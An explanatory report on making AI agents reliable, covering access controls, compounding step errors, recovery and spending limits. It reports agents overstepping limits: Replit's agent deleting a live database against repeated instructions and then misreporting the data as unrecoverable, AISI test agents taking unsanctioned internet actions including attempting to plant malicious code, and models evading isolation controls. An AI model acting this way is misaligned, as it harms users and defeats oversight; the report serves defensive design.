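An agent may take an action even when its model can identify the action as dangerous. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models recognised risky actions more than 98% of the time when asked about them, but acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases when placed in the same situations as agents. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the share of safe actions from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 5% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models are old, and the test used only situations in which some agent had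 already acted dangerously, so these figures greatly overstate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. They are better evidence that safety guidelines in the prompt help a good deal but still leave many failures.

In July 2025, an instruction failed in this way on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. The agent deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building. The database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. SaaStr reports that it had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop changing the code, and that the agent continued. The agent then reported that nobody could recover the data, but SaaStr recovered it.

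The agent could delete the data because it had write access to a database that served both for testing and for the live app. SaaStr had assumed that these were separate. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company then separated the two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database directly and reads it through a read-only copy. However, when a user publishes a new version of an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database still carry over to the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection in this case depends on a person reading the warning.

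Replit's new rule is firmer than SaaStr's eleven warnings because software applies it after the model produces its output. A database that rejects the agent's commands will do so even if the model misreads an instruction, loses track of it in a long session or follows a planted one instead. Microsoft's *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk* recommends this kind of control, which blocks prohibited actions "regardless of model output", and advises denying everything the task does not require. IMDA adds that prompts tend to vary from one user to the next, while an organisation can set an access rule once for everyone.

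Access rules cannot cover every risk. IMDA notes that model-based safeguards can work better where nobody can write a fixed rule, as with harmful content, which takes many forms. The retailer's software can ensure that the agent emails only the customer who placed the order, but it could not easily ensure that the email is polite.

### Access that nobody meant the agent to use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gap in its own research. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source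 project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and no agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the cause as a capability broader than the authority AISI meant to grant. The refund agent's original email tool has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it could send email to anyone.

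The figure of ten runs in 122 can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because neither model is publicly available in the form AISI tested. But the incident, like ToolPrivBench, suggests that obstacles make agents more likely to overstep. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards unsanctioned solutions. This only partly explains the overstepping, since it also happened in runs where agents had everything they needed.

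AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. It concludes that containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits. But controls outside the model can also fail, because a capable agent may find a flaw in the software that enforces them. Bhushan contrasts AISI's case with evaluations at OpenAI in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them.

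### The cost of too little access

An agent with too little access fails at tasks it could have done, and someone else has to do them. Microsoft lists the extra design and engineering work among the drawbacks of strict controls. *Authorization Architectures* argues that researchers should measure how often a control blocks legitimate actions, how much it burdens users and how much delay it adds, as well as how many attacks it stops. It also reports that the field has no agreed way to do this, so a high rate of blocked attacks does not show that a control is worth having.

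The retailer can roughly estimate whether removing the database tool is worthwhile. Suppose that three cases in 100 need a correction to a customer's record, such as fixing a misspelled address. Without the tool, the agent hands these cases to a member of staff, who spends five minutes on each. At $24 an hour, each correction costs $2, which is an average of 6 cents across all cases. The expected loss from a corrupted database is $1.20 per case, based on the made-up figures used earlier. On these numbers, removing the tool is worthwhile unless more than 60% of cases need a correction.

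An agent that lacks the right tool may also look for another way to finish the task. If the retailer removed the refund tool but kept the database tool, an agent with an unhappy customer might mark the order as refunded in the database without returning any money. Removing general tools before narrow ones is therefore safer, as is giving the agent something it is permitted to do when it is stuck, such as using the handover tool. IMDA similarly recommends a defined way for an agent to request wider permissions.

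The retailer can often narrow a tool instead of granting it in full or removing it. A tool that changes only the delivery address on the order under discussion would handle most of the corrections and could not damage the rest of the database. Replit's read-only copy is a similar compromise, because the agent can still inspect live data to find a fault but cannot delete that data.

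## How the number of steps affects the chance of failure

The refund agent now has six tools, but it may still take up to 20 steps on a case. A step is one decision or tool call, and the agent can get any step wrong. It might open the wrong order, misread the delivery date, or enter a refund of $480 instead of $48.

### The simple model

Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the outcome of one step has no effect on the others, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and N steps right with probability p multiplied by itself N times:

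P(task succeeds) = p^N

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent has an even chance of completing all N steps without a failure when p^N = 0.5. Solving for N gives ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999.

| Accuracy per step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 36% | 1% | 14 steps |
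| 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

If the refund agent is 99% accurate per step, it succeeds in 82% of 20-step cases and 92% of eight-step cases. The kettle case took four steps, which gives a 96% chance of success. To succeed in 99% of 20-step cases, the agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task a model has an even chance of completing ten times as long, although the gain would look tiny on a test of single steps. For the retailer, a model with 99.9% accuracy would complete 98% of 20-step cases without error, while a model with 99% accuracy would complete 92% of eight-step cases. Choosing a better model can therefore matter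 more than cutting steps, although the retailer can do both.

The formula's strict assumptions don't always hold, because real agents may become less accurate during a run and sometimes notice and fix an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats p^N only as a baseline, since the true chance of success can be well above or below it.

### Success on longer tasks

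*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. With a standard agent loop, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Success then levelled off, at 52.1% on tasks longer than two hours.

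Human time is only a rough guide to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. When completed parts of a task earned credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This fits the idea that the number of steps affects the chance of failure more than human time does, though coding and document work also differ in other ways.

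Khanal and colleagues found a clear decline in success as tasks get longer. They conclude that success falls faster than p^N predicts, but their results do not show that this is generally true. They assume that long tasks have about four times as many steps as short ones, so they raise a model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power to predict its rate on long tasks. For Qwen3 30B this predicts 33%, and the model scored 22.2%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted, including DeepSeek V3, which scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74%.

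*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps directly, in 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each point revealed only the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with chains of four links, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight links and 27% with 16. A curve of the p^N kind fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

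But p did not stay constant. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Some of that fall comes from earlier errors carrying forward. In one task, models applied a series of edits to a short text, where a single wrong edit spoils every later answer. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these accuracy levels are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform in late 2026.

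### How errors lead to more errors

An early error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models add up numbers from a list, telling them which number to add on each turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer errors. Models did worse on later turns when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it is probably weaker in current leading models, most of which work this way.

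Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. An agent stuck in a loop typically changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. A language model labelled the runs, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain.

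The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent recovered from an error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included successful runs. People classified 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. In customer-service tasks, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, and 8% of those steps were wrong, or about one per run. Agents therefore often succeed after an error, either because they correct it or because it turns out not to matter. The p^N model would count every such run as a failure.

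### When recovery matters more than length

A model with three states can account for recovery. In the version Wang and colleagues use, a run is clean, contaminated or failed. The refund agent's run is clean while everything the agent relies on is true. The run becomes contaminated if the agent opens the customer's toaster order from March and mistakes it for the kettle order. It fails once the agent refunds the toaster and the retailer can't get the money back.

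At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, or stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues set q at 3% and b at 5% for illustration, not from data, and compare no recovery with a recovery rate of 25% per step. The same settings give these results for runs of three lengths:

| | Ends clean | Fails for good |
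|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, no recovery | 78% | 4% |
| 8 steps, 25% recovery | 89% | 2% |
| 20 steps, no recovery | 54% | 18% |
| 20 steps, 25% recovery | 84% | 8% |
| 100 steps, no recovery | 5% | 89% |
| 100 steps, 25% recovery | 58% | 36% |

Adding recovery to a 20-step run raises the share of clean endings to 84%, while cutting the run to eight steps without recovery raises it only to 78%. But shortening the run does more to prevent permanent failures, because a contaminated agent has less time to do something it can't undo. A short run may therefore be better when avoiding irreversible damage matters more than finishing the task correctly.

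An agent can recover only from errors that it or something else detects. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates errors of syntax, which the software running the call catches, from errors of meaning, which it does not. If the refund agent leaves a digit out of an order number, the lookup returns an error message, but if it enters another order's number, the lookup returns that order with no sign of a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a test by Kraishan (2026), *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

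### How long a task leading models can finish

The best-known measurements of task length use human time instead of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

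These horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This growth fits the argument that small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

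The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons also describe tasks whose answers a program can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Designing evaluations takes judgement, and so does deciding whether a customer's story about a cracked kettle is believable.

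A retailer also needs an agent that succeeds far more than half the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If failures came at a constant rate, as in the p^N model, the 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

That estimate is crude, because failures cluster on certain tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from retail tasks in the earlier benchmark τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and got the same task right eight times in a row 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have managed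 eight in a row only 2% of the time. If the refund agent's failures also cluster, the retailer may gain more from finding the kinds of case the agent always gets wrong and sending those to staff than from shortening every case.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, an agent that processes 400 refunds in a day is doing 400 short tasks rather than one long one. An error in one refund does not affect the next unless the agent stores the error in memory and reads it again later.

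### Failed tasks and harmful ones

The p^N model estimates how often an agent fails to complete a task correctly, not how often it does harm. If the refund agent can't find an order and hands the case to a colleague, it has failed at the task, but the customer has lost only a little time. Wang and colleagues call this safe termination. In 92 of their 95 failed runs, the agents took no action on a shared system or on one belonging to someone else, because they were answering questions and writing programs in sealed environments.

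Earlier figures for the refund agent were based on one wrong refund in every 50 cases. If 20-step cases fail 18% of the time, about one failure in nine is a wrong payment, and the others are cases that the agent abandons, hands over or wrongly refuses. An agent can also do harm while completing a task, as when the small model in ToolPrivBench enrolled a student by bypassing the enrolment rules.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that failed and also did mild harm. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting made the run long, but the agent's only effects outside itself were the renamed account and the misdirected message. To assess harm, designers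 should therefore look first at the steps that change something and at the information the agent relies on when it takes them.

### Fixed procedures and free planning

In a fixed procedure, software decides the order of the steps and the model carries out only the steps that need a model. For a damaged item, the procedure might be to find the order, check the policy, assess the damage, pay and confirm. With free planning, the model chooses each step as it goes. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used fixed procedures.

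A fixed procedure removes many chances for an agent to plan badly. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the description of the task or the rule for stopping. But a fixed procedure does not make the remaining steps more accurate, since the models that Sinha and colleagues tested had a complete plan and still made mistakes carrying it out.

The larger gain may come from letting ordinary code do the steps that have an exact rule. Code can subtract two dates to check whether a delivery falls within the 30-day limit, or compare two amounts to check whether a refund exceeds the price paid. If code takes over four of the eight steps in a case and makes no errors, an agent that is 99% accurate on each remaining step raises its chance of getting the whole case right from 92% to 96%.

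Fixed procedures cost more to build and maintain, and they handle only the cases someone foresaw. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked might want a replacement lid instead of a refund, which a refund procedure has no step for. A mistake in the procedure also recurs in every case. The retailer could use a fixed procedure for common refunds and hand the others to staff. Free planning makes more sense when cases vary too much for that arrangement, and it becomes less risky as models improve.

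### Fewer steps and a step limit

When several steps are combined into one request, the model still has to do the work of each step. When Mittal gave models all the operations in a single prompt, success fell with each added operation at about the same rate as before, and from a lower starting point. Shortening the history the models could see made success fall faster. A better way to cut steps is to remove decisions. If the order lookup returns the item, price and delivery date together, the agent makes one call instead of three. Cutting too many steps can also add risk, because an agent that skips the policy search has to guess the rule.

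A step limit stops an agent that is stuck, but it doesn't make any single step more accurate. Failed runs are often longer because the agent keeps trying, so failure is partly a cause of length rather than a result of it. A limit also cuts off some agents that would have succeeded. In the customer-service runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, a limit of 15 steps would have stopped 28% of the failed runs and 15% of the successful ones.

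A rule against repetition is more selective. Khanal and colleagues ended a run if the agent made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps. This rule stops simple loops and rarely interrupts useful work, but an agent that changes its inputs slightly each time would not trigger it.

What the software does when an agent reaches its step limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the software stops the refund agent just after a payment, the customer gets no confirmation, and a member of staff who doesn't know about the payment might issue another. The software should pass the case to staff with a record of what the agent has already done.

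Suppose the retailer lowers its limit from 20 steps to eight. The kettle case would still finish with four steps to spare. If one case in 20 needs more than eight steps, and handing each of those to staff costs $2, as in the earlier example, the lower limit costs an average of 10 cents per case.

### Checks and approvals between steps

Checking every step can prevent more failures than shortening the run. Suppose the check catches three-quarters of the agent's errors, and the agent then corrects them. Accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.75%, and a 20-step case succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 92% for an eight-step case without checks. But each check takes time and money and can raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, about a third of 20-step cases will have at least one false alarm.

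A few checks in the right places are usually better. Errors tend to enter early, so one useful place is just after the refund agent identifies the order and what the customer wants. Another is just before it pays, which is the last chance to stop a wrong refund.

A check is also more useful if it draws on evidence the agent has overlooked. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading that evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, and that checking the agent's beliefs against the state of its environment could have done so in 43%. They did not rerun the agents to test this. A second model could act as the reviewer, but when Fan and colleagues had 20 models grade individual steps, the models leaned towards calling them correct. For the refund agent, code that compares the customer, item and amount with the order record would be cheaper and more dependable,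 though it could not judge whether a photo shows a cracked kettle.

Some systems save the agent's state at intervals so that the agent can return to an earlier state after an error. Wang and colleagues estimate that this would have been enough to recover only 35 of the 95 failed runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same bad plan again. Restoring an earlier state also doesn't undo the agent's outside effects, and the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the required contents of such a saved state as an open research question.

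A person can provide the check instead. If approving a refund takes one minute at $24 an hour, each approval costs 40 cents, and 400 approvals take almost seven hours of staff time a day. If wrong refunds cost an average of $1.20 per case, as assumed earlier, requiring approval for every refund saves money only if it prevents more than a third of that loss. If staff approve only the largest tenth of refunds, the cost falls to an average of 4 cents per case, but they won't see mistakes in the smaller ones.

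People also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. The approval screen should therefore show the order record and the customer's photo next to the proposed amount, since the agent's summary would repeat any mistake it had made about the order.

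## How transactions turn errors into losses

If the refund agent misreads a delivery date, the retailer loses money only when the agent acts on the mistake in a transaction, such as a payment. To judge this risk, a designer needs to know both the expected loss, which is what errors cost on average, and the worst-case loss, which is the most the agent can commit before someone stops it.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

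Expected loss is the product of three quantities:

expected loss = transactions × error rate × loss per error

The draft agent pays up to 400 refunds a day, averaging $60 each. If 1% of them are wrong and the retailer never recovers the money, the expected loss on a day with 400 refunds is 400 × 0.01 × $60, or $240. The 1% is an assumption. At the rate assumed earlier, one wrong refund in 50, the loss would be $480. The rate applies to finished refunds, so it already includes the effect of mistakes at any step.

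Worst-case loss depends only on what the software allows, however rarely the agent errs:

worst-case loss = largest transaction × transactions possible before someone stops the agent

In the draft, the agent could pay 400 refunds of $500 a day, a total of $200,000. A software fault or an attacker might cause this even if the agent has worked well for months. A limit of $100 per refund reduces the maximum to $40,000 a day, and the retailer could reduce it further by limiting the daily total to, for example, $30,000.

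The same expected loss can come with very different worst days. If each refund has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the retailer will make more than ten wrong refunds in a day, worth about $600, roughly once a year. Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day a faulty update makes every refund wrong. The expected loss is still $240 a day, but the bad day costs $24,000.

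### How long an error can run

The daily figures assume that someone stops the agent within a day. Slower detection multiplies them.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Worst case in the draft | Worst case with both limits |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Three days, such as a long weekend | $600,000 | $90,000 |
| One week | $1,400,000 | $210,000 |

A retailer that compares refunds with its bank statement once a week should plan for the last row.

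Fast detection doesn't help much if the agent can reach its daily limit in minutes. At $100 each, 300 refunds would use up the $30,000, and software can send them before anyone can react. An hourly limit gives staff more time. With a limit of $3,000 an hour, a fault they notice after two hours costs at most $6,000. Refunds average $1,000 an hour if the agent works around the clock, so this limit still allows for an hour three times as busy as usual. The retailer should also count the daily total over the past 24 hours. If the count resets at midnight and there is no hourly limit, an agent that develops a fault just before midnight could commit $60,000 in a few minutes.

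Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the payments it has already sent. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and receives no reply, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still go through minutes later, or it may have already gone through and only the reply was lost. Nandi and colleagues designed a payment service that records each payment before authorising it. When an operator closes the books, the service accepts no new payments and waits until every recorded one has either finished or become impossible. They proved in Lean, a program that checks proofs, that no payment can go through after that. They tested the service only with a simulated payment provider, and the guarantee fails if the agent or a member of staff can pay by another route.

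Refunds in transit add to the worst case if the software waits for the payment system to confirm a refund before counting it towards the $30,000. If the software counts refunds when it approves them, the total already includes those in transit.

Lowering a limit in an emergency can leave a similar gap. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes an order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. Software that treats the order as already approved will still execute it. If the retailer cuts its limit from $500 to $100 while 50 approved refunds of $500 are waiting, it can still pay out another $25,000. Shajari proposes marking each approval with the version of the rules that applied, and rejecting it at payment if that version is out of date.

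### Whether the limits leave room for ordinary work

On a full day, 400 refunds averaging $60 come to $24,000. A $30,000 daily limit would still cover them if they were 25% larger than usual.

The $100 limit affects ordinary work more, because some legitimate refunds exceed it. If one refund in ten does, staff must approve 40 a day, which costs $16 at the earlier 40 cents each. That is cheap compared with the retailer's worst case of $200,000 a day, though those customers wait longer. A furniture shop would need a higher limit, since most of its refunds would exceed $100. The retailer can choose both limits by checking the spread of its refund amounts and its busiest days of the past year.

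The software should alert staff well before the total reaches the daily limit, and pass further cases to them once it does. Otherwise, a fault or a fraudster that used up the day's $30,000 by noon would block every legitimate refund until the next day.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

An error costs less if the retailer can undo it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring agents, scores actions from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to reverse. Here are six of its twelve categories, with examples from the refund agent.

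| Action | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 | Looks up the kettle order |
| Database insert with rollback | 0.20 | Adds a handover note for staff |
| Deletion with a way to restore | 0.70 | Deletes a customer record that has a backup |
| Email or other external message | 0.80 | Confirms the refund |
| Committed payment | 0.90 | Pays the $48 |
| Permanent deletion | 1 | Deletes a customer record that has no backup |

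Only the database tool could have made the two deletions, and the retailer has removed it. A payment scores high because getting the money back usually takes someone else's cooperation. The customer with the kettle might return a second $48 paid by mistake, but the retailer can't count on it.

The researchers set the scores by judgement and advise organisations to change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to undo. In their simulation, dropping reversibility from the risk estimate lowered the rank correlation between estimated and true risk from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger fall than dropping any other factor caused. This result partly reflects how they designed the simulation, because they gave riskier tasks less reversible actions. The score of 0 for reading also leaves out the risk of leaking personal data.

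Designers can make some actions easier to reverse. If the retailer holds each refund for two hours before releasing the money, staff can cancel a wrong one with a click. Nandi and colleagues note that payment providers already let a business create a payment first and authorise it later. Holding refunds delays them for every honest customer, so the retailer might hold only those above, say, $50.

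### How an insurer might price the risk

Xu and colleagues use the reversibility scores to price insurance for an agent's work. They price one task at a time, using the customer's assets and the log of what the agent did. Software scores each logged action, and its reversibility score multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads adds nothing. The combined score gives an estimated chance of failure, which the software turns into an expected insured loss after any deductible and policy limit. The premium is then

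P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected insured loss. CVaR₉₅(L), the conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, which is lower than the loss in the true worst case. The insurer chooses θ, which sets how much it adds for its margin, and λ, which sets how much it adds for bad outcomes.

In their worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs a bulk change on a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and score 0. The estimated chance of failure starts at 5% and jumps from 6% to 23% at the bulk change, which the agent runs without a trial first. The final estimate is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the average of the worst 5% at about $18,327, and they add a $50 fee:

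1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

The $18,327 figure looks too low. If the agent has a 22% chance of losing about $29,200, then the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses and should average at least $29,200. The premium would then be at least $15,586.

At either price, preventing the loss makes more sense than insuring it, since a premium only moves the loss to the insurer. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80, which pays for itself if it prevents just over 1% of the expected loss. They therefore recommend a review whenever it would save more than it costs. When they applied this rule to logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, 19% of the tasks needed review, and the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, to about $3,100. A rule of reviewing every task that used a dangerous type of tool required reviews of 26% of tasks, and this average fell only to about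 $5,000.

Insurers have no history of claims for agents yet, so Xu and colleagues estimated losses by writing rules that assign a dollar amount to each real log. Some of their other results come from 25,000 simulated tasks. To check that the amounts were plausible, they collected 31 public cases, ranging from $812 for wrong advice by an Air Canada chatbot to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the amounts. The researchers say the results can be used to rank policies but not to set insurance rates.

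In the simulation, pricing each task separately instead of setting one flat price per product reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. This supports the view that the same model carries very different risks in different deployments. Some of the reduction is due to the set-up, in which customers' average assets ranged from $2,000 to $250,000.

Even premiums that included a charge for bad outcomes often failed to cover the claims. They were sufficient in only 24% of simulated portfolios when λ was 0.3, as in the worked example, and in 80% when λ was 1. A faulty model update can also affect every customer who uses that model at once, and an insurer cannot spread that risk by signing up more of them.

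### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

Several payments can each be within a limit but together exceed what the organisation meant to allow. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. Checking each purchase more accurately would not catch this, because the violation appears only in the total. Similarly, the refund agent could pay $480 as five refunds of $96.

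*SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists repetition, splitting and timing as ways in which valid payments can exceed the intended limits. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an agent that gets an error when it tries to pay $480 may try smaller amounts. Zhang and colleagues add that several agents working together can spread payments among themselves so that each stays within its own limit.

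Kurady and colleagues' remedy is to check a running total before each payment. The total has to cover the right thing, and their method fails if one customer has several accounts that the software treats as separate people. The refund agent needs more than one total:

- **Per order.** Refunds can never exceed the price paid, so the agent cannot refund the $48 kettle twice.
- **Per customer.** A monthly total reveals someone who claims again and again on different orders.
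- **Per day.** The $30,000 limit covers all refunds together.

Published designs combine such totals with other rules. *APort Vault* (2026) gives example permissions ranging from $50,000 for any recipient down to $500 for one approved recipient, with a daily cap. *AESP* (2026) proposes eight checks, including checks on the amount, the recipient, the time of day, the balance left afterwards and the running limits, as well as a review of the first payment. Its software approves a payment that passes all the checks under any one active policy. A loose policy written for emergencies could therefore let through payments that the everyday policy would block.

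A check can also fail because it runs too early. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that must refer applicants to a manager if their past losses exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the application passes. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but nothing repeats the check, and the software issues a quote automatically. Checking the total just before issuing the quote would have caught the error.

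A running total can also fail if two requests read it at the same moment. Suppose the refund agent has $100 of its daily limit left and two copies of it each try to pay $90. Both see $100 available and both pay, which puts the total $80 over the limit. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, proposes reserving the money before paying. The first request then reduces the available amount to $10, so the second fails. The paper reports no tests of this design, but the principle is sound.

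### What causes agents to overspend

The best record of agents exceeding their budgets covers a different kind of spending, the bill for the agent's own use of a model. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. Most losses users reported were modest. The largest was about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days.

Khan sorted the causes into eight groups. Their counts add up to 110 because they also include 47 related entries, mostly requests for budget features and developers' admissions that such features were missing.

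| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated a failing call | 27 |
| The software did not show costs properly | 22 |
| The text sent to the model kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied | 13 |
| The software had no spending limit | 12 |
| Work passed to several other agents | 11 |
| The software ignored cost-related settings | 6 |
| Images or other media inflated the cost | 6 |

These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the same entries, agreement was only moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so it is safer to call retry loops common than to call them the main cause. The catalogue also doesn't measure how often agents overspend, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned the problem. Khan found no case in which a fix arrived before a user had paid, but people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

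A retry loop is more dangerous for an agent that pays out money. If the refund agent receives no reply from the payment system and tries again, the customer may get $48 twice. The software can prevent this by giving each refund a unique code, so the payment system recognises the second request as a repeat. Nandi and colleagues' service also records each planned payment before sending it, so it cannot send the payment again when it restarts after a crash.

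Khan's tests also show that limiting an agent's steps doesn't reliably limit its spending. Software that counted the agent's calls or turns let it spend up to about 14 times its budget, because some calls cost far more than others. Software that added up the cost after each call allowed one call too many. The agent stayed within its budget only when the software estimated the cost of each call first and blocked any that would exceed the budget. Similarly, the refund agent could still pay several $100 refunds in one case if it were limited to eight steps. Its software should check each refund against the remaining budget before paying.

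### Budgets for several agents

Budgets are harder to enforce when one agent passes work to others. If a main agent has $1,000 and lets three sub-agents each spend up to $1,000, they could spend $3,000 in total. Khan tested a version of this problem in which sub-agents checked a shared budget at the same time and then spent from it. They exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with three more careful designs, including an ordinary counter that only one agent could use at a time.

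One way to keep two agents from spending the same money is to split the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), software for building agents, a main agent that gives a sub-agent $300 of its $1,000 has $700 left. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent -$300 would have raised the main agent's allowance to $1,300. The developers fixed this in the next version. Splitting can also leave one sub-agent without money while another has some to spare, unless the software returns what is left over.

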